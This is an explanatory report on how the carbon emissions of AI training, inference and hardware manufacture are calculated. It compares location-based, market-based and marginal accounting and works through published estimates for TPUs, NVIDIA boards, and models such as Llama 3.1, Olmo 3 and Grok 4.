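# The carbon footprint of AI computation: how training, inference and model-driven search are measured, and how their emissions can be cut

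## How a computation becomes an emission

The carbon footprint of AI computation is the greenhouse gas that building and running AI models adds to the atmosphere. Most of it comes from power stations that burn coal and gas to supply the electricity, and from the factories that make chips and servers. The computers are mostly in data centres, large buildings that also house the equipment that powers and cools them. According to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper on carbon accounting for companies that use AI, data centres used roughly 5% of US electricity in 2025 and will probably use between 9% and 17% by 2030. Data centres also store files and stream video, so AI accounts for only part of that demand, but its share is growing.

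Analysts calculate the emissions of a computation by multiplying a few quantities, and almost every published figure for AI uses some version of this calculation. Nobody measures the emissions directly, because they come from power stations that may be hundreds of kilometres from the computer and that also supply homes and factories.

### Training, inference and search

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, computers run the model over large amounts of data and adjust the parameters until the output improves. Inference is running the trained model to produce output. Training happens before anyone uses the model, whereas inference happens every time someone asks it something.

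Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model writes its answer one token at a time, so a longer answer takes more computation.

In this field, "search" means generating and comparing many candidate answers or programs. For example, a programmer who wants a faster sorting routine might have a model write two hundred versions, time each one, and then ask for improvements to the fastest. Writing each version requires inference, and timing it requires ordinary computation. This report always uses "web search" to mean looking up pages on the internet.

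### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a device uses electricity, measured in watts. Energy is the total amount it uses over a period. The U.S. Energy Information Administration defines one watt-hour as the energy of one watt used for one hour. A thousand watt-hours make a kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on household bills. The U.S. Department of Energy gives the example of a 100-watt light bulb, which uses one kWh in ten hours. People often confuse power with energy, but calculating a chip's energy use requires knowing both its wattage and how long it ran.

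The best way to find how much energy a computing job uses is to meter it. Failing that, researchers multiply the hours each processor ran by its rated maximum heat output, which manufacturers publish. *A Checklist to assess the energy and carbon impacts of ML/AI applications* (Dainelli, Mozaffari and colleagues, 2026) notes that this estimate can be too high, because the chip may be only partly busy, or too low, because it leaves out the rest of the server.

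Electricity is harder to attribute to a single computation when machines are shared, because a server draws a lot of power even when idle. *Carbon accounting in the Cloud* (Schneider and Mattia, 2024) describes how Google divides the electricity of its data centres among users, and puts the idle draw of an average server at about 45% of its peak. If a second, identical task joins one that already keeps a machine 40% busy, the power rises by only about 30%. Google assigns the idle power to whoever has reserved the machines and splits the rest by actual use.

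The paper uses a hypothetical example to show how much footprints depend on this rule. Two users each do half the work of a cluster at night, while it draws 12 megawatts, 6 of them idle power. The rule assigns 9 megawatts to the user with the reservation and 3 to the other, for the same amount of work. This is defensible because demand for standby machines leads Google to install them, but a different rule would give different footprints from the same meter readings.

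### From the computer to the building

A data centre also needs electricity for cooling and lighting, and it loses some converting the supply to the form computers need. Power usage effectiveness (PUE), the standard measure of this overhead, is the centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators* (2026), the international standard for the ratio, sets the measurement period at twelve continuous months and counts storage and network equipment among the computers.

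A PUE of 1.1 means that each kilowatt-hour of computing adds 0.1 kilowatt-hours of overhead. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* proposes a default of 1.10 for the largest cloud companies and 1.56, a global industry average, when the customer does not know the provider.

PUE measures a building's overhead relative to its computers' electricity use, but not whether the computers do anything useful. Suppose the computers use 100 units of electricity and overhead uses 20, for a PUE of 1.2. If the operator switches off some idle servers, cutting the computers' use to 80 while overhead stays at 20, total consumption falls from 120 units to 100, but the PUE rises to 1.25. ISO/IEC discourages comparing the PUEs of different data centres directly, because too many other things differ between them.

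### From electricity to greenhouse gas

The emissions from a computation's electricity use are the kilowatt-hours it uses multiplied by the carbon intensity of the supply, which is the number of grams of CO2e emitted per kilowatt-hour. CO2e, or carbon dioxide equivalent, expresses methane, nitrous oxide and the fluorinated gases in some cooling systems as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. The calculation follows the general rule of greenhouse gas accounting, given in Deloitte's *Glossary of Selected Terms*, which is to multiply a measure of activity by an emissions factor.

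Carbon intensity depends on which power stations are running, so it changes with place and hour. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* uses a US average of 341 grams per kilowatt-hour, but the figure for the dirtiest region is more than five times that for the cleanest.

Generating the electricity that computation uses causes operational emissions, and making the chips, servers and data centres causes embodied emissions. Embodied emissions occur before the machine is switched on, so they can't be measured while a job runs. An accountant has to take the manufacturer's total, or someone else's estimate of it, and assign a share to each job that uses the machine.

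The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification* sets out the usual way to assign a job its share of a machine's embodied emissions. It multiplies those emissions by the fractions of the machine's lifetime and capacity that the job reserves. In the specification's example, a device has 1,000 kg of embodied emissions and lasts four years, so reserving the whole device for one hour accounts for about 28 grams. Reserving a quarter of it for that hour would account for about 7 grams.

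The lifespan used in that calculation is partly an accounting choice. Google Cloud's *Carbon Footprint reporting methodology* spreads the embodied emissions of equipment over four years and those of buildings over twenty, to match the company's financial accounts, although the company reports that its equipment lasts significantly longer in practice. Over six years, the embodied emissions for the same hour would be 19 grams instead of 28. Definitions of embodied emissions also differ, since the Green Software Foundation includes disposal of the device and Google Cloud does not.

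### The equation, worked once

Put together, the chain looks like this:

> emissions = computer energy × PUE × carbon intensity + a share of embodied emissions

In a hypothetical job, a server draws 500 watts for 20 hours, using 10 kWh. The data centre has a PUE of 1.1, so the building uses 11 kWh for the job. The local grid emits 350 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, so the operational emissions are 11 × 350 = 3,850 grams, or 3.85 kg. Adding 0.5 kg for the job's share of embodied emissions brings the total to 4.35 kg of CO2e.

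Anyone using a published energy figure in this calculation should check whether it already includes the overhead. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025), a review of AI's footprint, defines energy as power × run time × PUE, so the invented job's energy would be 11 kWh rather than 10. Multiplying by 1.1 again would count the overhead twice.

### Whose emissions are they?

Companies report their emissions in three groups, called scopes, under rules from the GHG Protocol, a partnership of businesses, governments and campaign groups. Scope 1 covers direct emissions from things a company owns or controls, such as boilers and vehicles. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the energy it buys, mostly electricity. Scope 3 covers all other emissions in its value chain, including those from the goods and services it buys, its capital equipment and its employees' travel.

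Whether an emission counts as scope 1, 2 or 3 depends on who is reporting it. Google Cloud sorts the emissions of its data centres into all three scopes, then allocates them to customers according to use. Each customer reports its whole allocation as scope 3.

| Source of the emissions | Scope for the data centre's operator | Scope for the cloud customer |
|---|---|---|
| Diesel burned for backup power; leaks of coolant | 1 | 3 |
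| Bought electricity for computers, cooling and lighting | 2 | 3 |
| Making the servers and the building | 3 | 3 |

If the invented job ran in such a centre, the operator would report 3.85 kg under scope 2 and 0.5 kg under scope 3. The customer who ordered it would report 4.35 kg under scope 3. The power company that burned the fuel would report most of the same gas under scope 1. This repetition is deliberate, since each of them can do something about the emissions, but it means that adding different companies' accounts together does not give a valid total.

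The equation has no term for scope 1 emissions such as those from backup diesel or leaking coolant. This omission usually causes little error, because scope 1 emissions are typically minimal for AI systems, according to *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field. A data centre with its own gas-fired power plant is an exception. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* follows the convention of counting emissions from fuel burned on site in an operator's own plant under scope 1 instead of scope 2, which doesn't change the amount emitted.

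For a company that only buys AI services, nearly all emissions from its AI use fall in scope 3, where the rules are loosest. The GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard* requires companies to report scopes 1 and 2 but lets them decide whether and how to report scope 3. A company can therefore comply with the standard and omit all the AI it buys, unless another rule requires it to report those emissions. The current edition dates from 2004. The GHG Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026) schedules a draft of the next edition for the second quarter of 2027 and publication for the end of 2028.

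### Three choices that move any result

Two careful analysts can publish very different numbers for the same job if they count different things, use different carbon intensities, or report the result in different units. The invented job shows how much each choice can change the number.

| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| The job as worked above | 4.35 kg |
| Count only the computers' electricity | 3.5 kg |
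| Count two failed trial runs of the same size as well | 13.05 kg |
| Use a grid at 50 g/kWh | 1.05 kg |
| Use a grid at 700 g/kWh | 8.2 kg |
| State the result per answer, if the job produced 1,000 | 4.35 g |
| State it per correct answer, if 600 were correct | 7.25 g |

The measurement boundary defines what an analyst counts. Leaving out the overhead and the hardware lowers this job's figure by about a fifth, while adding the failed attempts triples it. Both figures are valid if the analyst states the boundary.

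Carbon intensity has the widest effect here, and it changes the embodied share as well as the total. For the same server, embodied emissions make up about 11% of the job's total on the 350-gram grid and nearly half on the 50-gram grid. As electricity gets cleaner, hardware manufacturing therefore accounts for a larger share of the remaining emissions. Analysts also disagree about which intensity to use for the same place: the average of the local grid, a market-based figure that credits a company for clean power it has bought, or a marginal figure for the power stations that respond to extra demand.

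The choice of unit can change which of two models appears to emit less. The Green Software Foundation requires its users to choose one unit at the start, such as a request, a user or a training run, and to use it for every component. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* recommends kilograms of CO2e per million tokens, because companies pay by the token and so already track them. Token counts are not fully comparable across models, though, since different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens. They also measure an answer's length rather than its worth. If one model needs 5,000 tokens to answer a question that another answers in 500, and both have the same emissions per token, the first emits ten times as much per answer.

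## Converting electricity and hardware into carbon

The same kilowatt-hour can have several carbon intensities, because there are several defensible ways to assign power stations' emissions to the people who use their electricity. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, counting idle machines and cooling as well as busy chips. The paper puts the carbon intensity of the electricity that Google's data centres used in 2024 at 345 grams per kilowatt-hour by the location-based method and 94 by the market-based method.

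> Location-based: 0.00024 kWh × 345 g/kWh = 0.083 g of CO2e
>
> Market-based: 0.00024 kWh × 94 g/kWh = 0.023 g of CO2e

The location-based result is 3.7 times the market-based one, for the same prompt on the same machines.

### Location-based and market-based accounting

The location-based method uses the average carbon intensity of the grid where the computer is. Google's 345 grams is an average over all its data centres, so the emissions from a single prompt may be much higher or lower, depending on where it was answered.

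The market-based method uses the company's contracts instead. A wind farm can sell a certificate for each megawatt-hour it generates, either with the electricity or separately, and whoever buys the certificate may count that megawatt-hour as clean. Google's purchases in 2024 lowered its figure from 345 to 94 grams per kilowatt-hour, a reduction of 0.060 grams for the median prompt.

Buying certificates does not lower the location-based figure. Schneider, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware*, a study of Google's AI chips, call it essential for comparing machines, because clean energy purchases vary between operators and over time. The main objection is that companies get almost no credit for financing a wind farm. The figure can also be crude. The Green Web Foundation's *Greenhouse Gas Protocol Scope 2 Public Consultation Survey* (2026) response complains that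 location-based figures under the current rules can "diverge significantly from the reality on the grid".

Market-based accounting gives companies credit for buying clean energy, which they can control, and the money goes to clean generators. But if a wind farm would have been built and run anyway, buying its certificates lowers a company's reported emissions without lowering actual emissions. Google's market-based intensity fell by 30% between 2023 and 2024, from 135 grams to 94, while its location-based intensity fell by only 6%, from 366 to 345. About half of the 41-gram market-based drop therefore came from Google buying more clean energy relative to its electricity use. Someone who saw only the market-based figures would think the grids supplying Google had improved far more than they had.

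Companies that follow the GHG Protocol's electricity rules must report both location-based and market-based emissions if they have contracts for clean electricity. No equivalent rule applies to the emissions of a single product, and Elsworth and colleagues use market-based emissions throughout their results.

### Annual and hourly matching

Current market-based rules let a company match its clean-energy purchases to its electricity use over a whole year and across a very large area. Schneider and colleagues point out that the United States and Canada count as one market, although they contain many separate grids. A data centre in Virginia can therefore count solar power generated in California at noon towards the electricity it uses at midnight.

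Suppose a company buys as much solar electricity in a year as its data centres use. With annual matching, every prompt has market-based emissions of zero. With hourly matching, a 0.24 Wh prompt at noon still has zero emissions, but one at midnight has no solar generation to match it, and the surplus solar power from noon can't offset its emissions. If the unclaimed electricity at that hour comes from gas at 450 grams per kilowatt-hour (an invented round number that the examples below reuse), the midnight prompt has emissions of 0.108 grams.

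Hourly matching makes it harder to claim clean power that could not have served the load, and it gives buyers a reason to pay for storage or for generation at night. Schneider and colleagues cite research that found it more effective than annual matching. But hourly matching also requires hourly data from meters and certificate registries, and the extra cost may lead some buyers to buy less clean energy. Google has begun to keep such records, using "granular certificates" to track clean energy hour by hour (Stauffer, 2026, *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy*).

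### Average and marginal emissions

The methods so far allocate emissions that have already happened. Someone deciding whether to run a job instead needs to know how much it would change the grid's emissions.

Grid operators usually run wind, solar and nuclear plants whenever they are available, because they cost little to run, and turn other plants up or down as demand changes. If a gas plant that emits 450 grams per kilowatt-hour supplies the extra electricity, one more 0.24 Wh prompt adds 0.108 grams, even if the grid's average is 100 grams per kilowatt-hour. If the grid has more wind power than it can use, the same prompt adds almost nothing.

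GHG Protocol's *Public Consultation Scope 2* (2025) draws the same distinction in accountants' terms. An "attributional" method assigns emissions to companies within set boundaries, whereas a "consequential" one estimates how emissions change across the whole system compared with what would otherwise have happened. GHG Protocol wants companies to report the two separately. Its staff have acknowledged that inventory totals "don't directly represent changes in atmospheric emissions", which seriously limits their use in choosing between actions.

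Marginal figures depend on modelling, because nobody can meter what would have happened without the extra demand. An analyst has to model which power station responded. The result also depends on the period considered. One prompt tonight changes the output of an existing plant, but a data centre that runs for ten years may cause someone to build a new power station, which could be a wind farm or a gas plant.

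Marginal figures also don't add up to a grid's total emissions. Suppose a grid generates 50 megawatt-hours from hydropower and 50 from coal at 900 grams per kilowatt-hour, emitting 45 tonnes. If coal always responds to changes in demand, every user's marginal intensity is 900 grams per kilowatt-hour, and their marginal emissions sum to 90 tonnes, twice what the grid emitted. Marginal figures are therefore better suited to making decisions than to compiling inventories, which call for average figures.

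### A data centre with its own gas turbines

If a data centre generates all its electricity in its own gas turbines at 450 grams per kilowatt-hour, the prompt causes 0.108 grams of emissions. The operator can work this out from the fuel it burns, so the amount is hard to dispute, but an outsider may look for these emissions in the wrong place.

Emissions from the operator's own turbines belong in scope 1, so the location-based and market-based methods, which cover scope 2, don't apply to them. Multiplying 0.24 Wh by a grid average of 345 grams per kWh would give 0.083 grams, which is 23% too low, and counting only the operator's scope 2 emissions would give zero.

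Who owns the gas turbines affects a data centre's reported emissions more than it should. If a separate company owns them and sells the electricity to the data centre, the emissions from the gas fall under the data centre's scope 2. The current market-based definition allows certificates bought separately from the electricity, so the data centre may be able to report zero market-based emissions while using power from gas burned next door. It couldn't do this with turbines it owned, because certificates apply only to purchased electricity.

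Marginal emissions are easier to determine when gas turbines power a data center directly than when it draws from a grid, because more computing means burning more gas. Whether the turbines emit more than a grid connection would depends on how the grid would have met the extra demand. The difference is small if the grid would have raised output at a similar gas plant, and large if it would have used spare wind power.

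### A job moved to a hydro-powered grid

Moving a job to a grid with a lower average carbon intensity can raise total emissions. Suppose a prompt moves from a grid that averages 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, where gas plants respond to changes in demand, to a hydro-powered grid that averages 20. The hydro grid normally exports its surplus to a neighbour. If the added demand reduces those exports, the neighbour burns more coal, which emits 900 grams per kilowatt-hour, more than the gas plants would have emitted.

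| How an analyst counts the move | Change per prompt |
|---|---|
| Location-based | −0.078 g |
| Market-based, if clean contracts cover both sites | 0 |
| Marginal, if the water would otherwise have bypassed the turbines | −0.108 g |
| Marginal, if the neighbour burns coal to replace the lost exports | +0.108 g |

The marginal results are the sum of the changes in emissions on both grids. The old grid burns less gas, which saves 0.108 grams of CO2, but replacing the hydropower with coal adds 0.216 grams, so total emissions rise by 0.108 grams. The company still reports a 94% cut under the location-based method.

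Hourly matching does not solve this, because a contract with the hydro plant would match the load by both hour and grid. The clean power must also be additional, meaning that without the new customer it would not have existed or would have gone to waste. A company could meet that condition by paying for enough new clean generation on the hydro grid to cover its load.

GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) records that some respondents thought moving to cleaner grids or cleaner hours could have a real effect on emissions, while others doubted that it achieved much. Both can be right, because the effect depends on whether the receiving grid has clean power to spare. A location-based saving alone is therefore poor evidence that emissions fell.

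### The revision of the GHG Protocol's electricity rules

The GHG Protocol published its current electricity rules in 2015 and began revising them in 2022. A working group of about 45 specialists drafted new rules, and the organisation consulted the public on them from October 2025 to January 2026.

For market-based accounting, the draft would have required large organisations to match their clean electricity purchases to their use hour by hour, and to buy from sources that could plausibly deliver electricity to them. Smaller organisations could have kept annual matching. For location-based accounting, companies would have had to use the most precise intensity figures available free from a credible public source. Precision about location would have taken priority over precision about time, so companies would have used a local annual average over a national hourly one. The draft also favoured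 figures that account for electricity imported from other grids.

The consultation drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries, most of them from companies, industry groups and consultants. Only 22% of respondents, and 12% of businesses, strongly favoured hourly matching, according to Trellis' *What’s next for the GHG Protocol’s Scope 2 overhaul*, though GHG Protocol had told respondents that the consultation was not a vote. Opponents mostly feared that hourly matching would discourage companies from buying clean energy, objected to the administrative work, or wanted it to be optional. Companies have an interest in rules that make their emissions look lower, but their concern about discouraging purchases still needs to be answered on its merits.

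The GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026) changed direction anyway in July 2026, when a supermajority supported, in an informal poll, developing two market-based metrics. Each reflects a different theory of how buying clean electricity cuts emissions. Under the "Three Pillars" theory, purchases should match use in time and place and support additional clean generation, so that the money funds clean capacity where and when companies need it. Under the "Market Expansion" theory, loose annual matching with few geographic limits attracts more buyers and so sends more money to renewable energy worldwide. The board left open whether companies would have to report both metrics, one, or neither.

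If both metrics remain, a Gemini prompt could have three official emissions figures for its electricity, one location-based and two market-based. Publishing all three would be awkward but more informative than publishing a single number, provided that companies don't advertise only the lowest.

GHG Protocol is addressing marginal effects separately, by developing a statement in which companies would report the effects of their actions alongside their inventories. In June 2026, the Clean Air Task Force published an open letter supporting such separate reports, provided they never compromise an accurate inventory (CATF, 2026). Trellis expected the electricity working group to also reconsider the subject when it reconvened in September.

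The new electricity rules will be part of the next *Corporate Standard*, which GHG Protocol is writing with ISO and which is due at the end of 2028. Until then, GHG Protocol (2026) advises companies that want to start early to report physical emissions, market-based emissions and the effects of their actions separately, without subtracting one from another.

Other organisations may move sooner. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which sets standards for corporate climate targets, has made hourly matching optional for now. But it will require major energy users to disclose how closely their electricity use matches renewable generation each hour (Wright, 2026, *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs*).

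### What a chip's life-cycle assessment counts

All these methods cover only electricity and leave out the emissions from making the computer. Estimating those requires a life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's emissions from raw material extraction to disposal.

Schneider and colleagues published the first assessment of this kind for AI accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the computation in AI. They studied five of Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Their unit of analysis was a complete computer, made up of several TPUs and the ordinary server that hosts them. For embodied emissions, they counted raw materials, manufacturing, transport, disposal and a share of the data centre's construction. They left out racks, network equipment and separate storage machines.

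Chip factories are the hardest part to model. *CO2-Meter* (Fu, Fan and Jiang, 2026) describes a common shortcut, which is to multiply the area of each chip by a standard figure for emissions per unit of area. Schneider and colleagues combined a model of factory processes with confidential manufacturing data, including the size of each chip, the proportion of chips that were usable and the proportion of fluorinated gases that the factory destroyed or captured. The usable proportion matters because each usable chip's footprint includes a share of the emissions from making the defective ones.

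Earlier studies often assumed about 150 kg of CO2e for each accelerator, based on consumer hardware. Google's figures for making and transporting a TPU range from 208 to 585 kg. The table adds each TPU's share of the host server and the building, and compares the total with emissions from six years of electricity use at Google's 2023 carbon intensities.

| Chip and year of deployment | Embodied | Electricity, market-based | Electricity, location-based | Embodied share, market- / location-based |
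|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4i, 2020 | 386 kg | 1,166 kg | 3,137 kg | 25% / 11% |
| TPU v4, 2020 | 693 kg | 2,301 kg | 6,187 kg | 23% / 10% |
| TPU v5e, 2023 | 402 kg | 1,154 kg | 3,104 kg | 26% / 11% |
| TPU v5p, 2023 | 1,101 kg | 4,288 kg | 11,532 kg | 20% / 9% |
| TPU v6e, 2024 | 692 kg | 2,141 kg | 5,759 kg | 24% / 11% |

Electricity is the largest source of emissions in every row. Of the v6e's 692 kg of embodied emissions, making and transporting the TPU accounts for 323 kg, its share of the host server for 260 kg and its share of the building for 109 kg. Counting only the accelerator would therefore miss more than half of the embodied emissions.

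NVIDIA has published footprints for two of its boards, each carrying eight accelerators. Climatiq, a carbon-data company, lists 1,312 kg for the H100 board, or 164 kg per accelerator, and 2,274 kg for the newer B200 board, or 284 kg per accelerator. Materials and components make up more than 90% of each total. According to NVIDIA, an outside party verified the footprints, which cover emissions only up to the factory gate. They exclude the host server and the data centre, so they can't be compared directly with Google's totals.

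### Spreading the total over use

A TPU v6e's 692 kg, spread over a six-year life of 52,560 hours, comes to about 13 grams an hour. If the chip does useful work for only half of those hours, the figure rises to about 26 grams per useful hour.

Dividing emissions by computation takes idle time into account. Schneider and colleagues propose a measure called compute carbon intensity, the grams of CO2e per quintillion (10^18) arithmetic operations. They use the number of operations that Google's machines actually performed, as recorded by the machines. The v6e has embodied emissions of 38 grams per quintillion operations, down from 114 for the v4i four years earlier.

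NVIDIA gives far lower figures for the same quantity of computation: 0.66 grams for the H100 board and 0.50 for the B200, a reduction of 24%. The difference in hardware can't explain a gap this large. Dividing the H100 board's 1,312 kg by 0.66 grams implies that it performs about 2 × 10^24 operations in its life, which would take almost four years of nonstop running at its advertised maximum speed. That maximum assumes the chip can skip some of the arithmetic, and real machines wait for data and sit idle. NVIDIA's figures are still useful for comparing its own two boards, but they would greatly underestimate the embodied emissions of a real job.

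Making the B200 board caused 73% more emissions than making the H100 board. The 24% improvement exists only because the B200 can do more than twice as much computation. A buyer who replaces each old board with a new one and doesn't use the extra capacity increases embodied emissions.

Elsworth and colleagues estimate that the median Gemini prompt produces 0.010 grams of emissions besides those from purchased electricity. They base this figure, which covers scopes 1 and 3, on the life-cycle assessment of the TPUs.

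| | Market-based | Location-based |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.023 g | 0.083 g |
| Other emissions | 0.010 g | 0.010 g |
| Total | 0.033 g | 0.093 g |
| Share of other emissions | 30% | 11% |

Both columns cover the same hardware and differ only in how they account for electricity. The 30% share is higher than the market-based shares in the TPU assessment mainly because Google's market-based intensity had since fallen from 135 grams to 94. Claims that hardware is becoming a large part of AI's footprint therefore depend partly on how much credit one gives clean-energy contracts.

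### Whether replacing chips early saves carbon

Newer chips do more computation per kilowatt-hour, but making them causes emissions. Scrapping an old chip doesn't undo the emissions from making it, so the fair comparison is between the emissions from running the old chip and those from making and running the new one.

The table shows results for Google's TPUs, calculated from Schneider and colleagues' figures. It gives the grams of CO2e per quintillion operations and the time it takes for the new chip's lower electricity use to offset the emissions from manufacturing it.

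| Replacement | Accounting | Running the old chip | Making and running the new chip | Time to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4i by v6e | Location-based | 929 g | 354 g | 4–5 months |
| v4i by v6e | Market-based | 346 g | 156 g | 1 year |
| v4 by v5p | Location-based | 709 g | 663 g | 3.3 years |
| v4 by v5p | Market-based | 263 g | 283 g | 9 years |
| v4i by v5e | Location-based | 929 g | 896 g | 4.5 years |
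| v4i by v5e | Market-based | 346 g | 398 g | 12 years |

Replacing a v4i with a v6e quickly saves enough carbon to offset the emissions from supplying the new chip, by both the location-based and market-based methods. The v6e uses about a third as much electricity for the same computation, and one v6e does the work of roughly five v4i chips. The other two replacements save a little carbon by the location-based method but increase emissions by the market-based method, because the new chips would have to run for longer than their assumed six-year life to break even. These totals include a share of the emissions from constructing the data centre, which a company wouldn't need to rebuild. Leaving that share out shortens every break-even time, but both replacements still increase emissions by the market-based method.

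When the two methods disagree, marginal emissions are the better guide, because the purpose of replacing a chip is to change what power stations emit. Replacing a v4 with a v5p breaks even on emissions in a little under three years if the electricity saved would have come from gas at 450 grams per kilowatt-hour, but never does if it would have come from surplus wind.

The calculation also assumes that the new chip takes over the old one's work and that the old one stops running. A company short of computing power may keep both running, in which case the new chip's manufacturing and electricity emissions add to those of the old one.

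## Emissions from training a model

A training run is one long computing job, usually spread over hundreds or thousands of accelerators. As with any other job, its operational emissions are its energy use multiplied by carbon intensity. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, calculate the energy like this:

> energy = hours of training × number of accelerators × average power of each × PUE

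Multiplying the first two terms gives accelerator-hours, the usual measure of a training run's size. A thousand chips running for ten hours and ten chips running for a thousand hours both count as 10,000 accelerator-hours.

Meta released enough information to apply the formula to Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters that anyone can download. Training took 30.84 million hours on NVIDIA H100 graphics processing units (GPUs), at 700 watts each, according to the copy of Meta's model card (the developer's description of the model) on Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page.

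> 30.84 million hours × 0.7 kW = 21.6 million kWh, or 21.6 gigawatt-hours (GWh)

The card lists location-based emissions of 8,930 tonnes of CO2e, which implies a carbon intensity of about 414 grams per kilowatt-hour. It lists market-based emissions as zero because Meta matches all its electricity use with renewable energy, according to NVIDIA's copy of the card.

Meta's figure of 8,930 tonnes for Llama 3.1 405B is probably much too low. It assumes that each H100 chip draws its maximum of 700 watts, which slightly overstates the chip's own use, but it does not appear to include the rest of the server or cooling. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) metered H100s during the training of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The chips averaged 620 to 649 watts in the longest stage. The researchers then multiplied by 1.74 to account for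 other server and network equipment, and by a PUE of 1.2. The same method would give Llama 3.1 405B about 41 GWh and 17,000 tonnes, nearly twice Meta's figure.

Training Meta's later Llama 4 took 7.38 million GPU-hours and emitted 1,999 tonnes by the location-based method, according to ConductAtlas' *Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Energy Disclosure* record of the model card. Emissions fell almost entirely because training used fewer GPU-hours, since emissions per GPU-hour barely changed.

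Developers of closed models, which customers can use but not download, often do not disclose the accelerator-hours, the power draw, or the location that determines PUE and carbon intensity. For this reason, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, has no power figures for many of the newest models.

### An estimate 88 times too high

When developers withhold inputs, outsiders have to assume them. In the best-known example, *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimated the emissions from a neural architecture search at Google. In this kind of search, a program generates many network designs, partly trains each one and keeps the best. Google's search found the Evolved Transformer, a more efficient variant of the Transformer design used in most language models.

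Strubell and colleagues estimated emissions of 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of CO2e, about five times their figure for the lifetime emissions of an average car, including fuel. Two years later, Patterson and colleagues recalculated the emissions as 3.2 tonnes.

| Correction | Estimate divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | – | 284 t |
| The search trained small models on small batches of data | 18.7 | 15.2 t |
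| Google's TPU v2 chips did more computation per kWh than the assumed NVIDIA P100s | 3.3 | 4.6 t |
| The data centre's PUE was 1.10, not 1.58 | 1.4 | 3.2 t |

Both calculations used almost the same carbon intensity for the grid. The main error was in the size of the task. Google's researchers had reported that the search took 979 million training steps, and Strubell and colleagues assumed that each step took as much computation as a step of training a full-size Transformer on eight GPUs. But the researchers had tested the designs on a smaller task, using a smaller model and an eighth of the data per step. These details were spread across several parts of their paper.

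Strubell and colleagues also calculated that the search would take 32,623 hours on a single TPU, almost exactly the figure Google later confirmed. They left the emissions blank because Google hadn't published the chip's power draw. With the 208 watts Google later measured, and their original assumptions about PUE and the grid, their estimate would have been 4.6 tonnes.

Patterson and colleagues included the people who ran the search, so they knew how it was done. Most of them also worked for Google, which had an interest in a lower estimate. But they published every step of the recalculation and thanked Strubell for suggestions on the paper.

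They also objected to press reports that treated the 284 tonnes as the emissions from training any one model. Developers run a search once for a type of problem and can reuse the design it finds. They estimated that using the Evolved Transformer for Meena, a Google chatbot, saved 48.5 tonnes, fifteen times what the search emitted. The estimate assumes that Google would otherwise have trained an equally good Meena with the ordinary Transformer.

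### Estimates for frontier models

The largest recent estimate is for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, started from what was known about the training of the model's predecessor, Grok 3, and assumed a scale-up based on xAI's public statements, which gave 246 million H100-hours. It then used an average draw of 525 watts (three-quarters of the 700-watt maximum), a multiplier of 2.03 for other hardware and a PUE of 1.2.

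> 246 million hours × 0.7 kW × 0.75 × 2.03 × 1.2 ≈ 310 GWh

xAI trained the model at a data centre in Memphis that relied on gas turbines, so Epoch AI used a carbon intensity of 490 grams per kilowatt-hour, and got about 154,000 tonnes.

Stanford HAI gives 72,816 tonnes for the same model, less than half of Epoch AI's figure. The report doesn't show the calculation, but 246 million hours at 700 watts would produce this amount at 423 grams per kilowatt-hour, close to a US average from several years ago. If the figure was calculated this way, it leaves out the rest of the servers and the cooling, and it applies a grid average to a site that burned gas. Epoch AI's figure is better. Both would still be wrong if the 246 million hours is wrong, and Epoch AI calls xAI's statements vague.

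Dividing each estimate by its H100-hours makes the differences in method easier to see.

| Estimate | H100-hours | Emissions | Per H100-hour | Power counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, Meta | 30.84 million | 8,930 t | 0.29 kg | GPUs at maximum draw |
| Grok 4, Stanford HAI | 246 million | 72,816 t | 0.30 kg | Apparently GPUs at maximum draw |
| Olmo 3 final runs, Morrison and colleagues | 1.49 million | 647 t | 0.44 kg | Metered GPUs, servers and building |
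| Grok 4, Epoch AI | 246 million | 154,000 t | 0.63 kg | GPUs at 75% of maximum, servers and building |

For an hour on the same type of chip, emissions in the last row are twice those in the first. Rankings of models by their published totals therefore partly reflect differences in method.

Training emissions have grown far more over time than differences in method can explain. Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model in 2020, emitted 552 tonnes, based on OpenAI's power measurements and the average carbon intensity of the US grid. Grok 4 is still the most recent model in Stanford HAI's chart of training emissions, although it is well over a year old. Its successors have probably used more electricity, since *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that the power required to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every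 year.

### Experiments and failed runs

All these figures cover only the final run, which produced the released model. Before it, developers test settings and data mixtures on smaller models, and some runs fail. Strubell and colleagues reported that a single training run of one language-analysis model emitted 39 pounds of CO2e. The whole project, with 4,789 training jobs over about six months, emitted 78,468 pounds, about 2,000 times as much.

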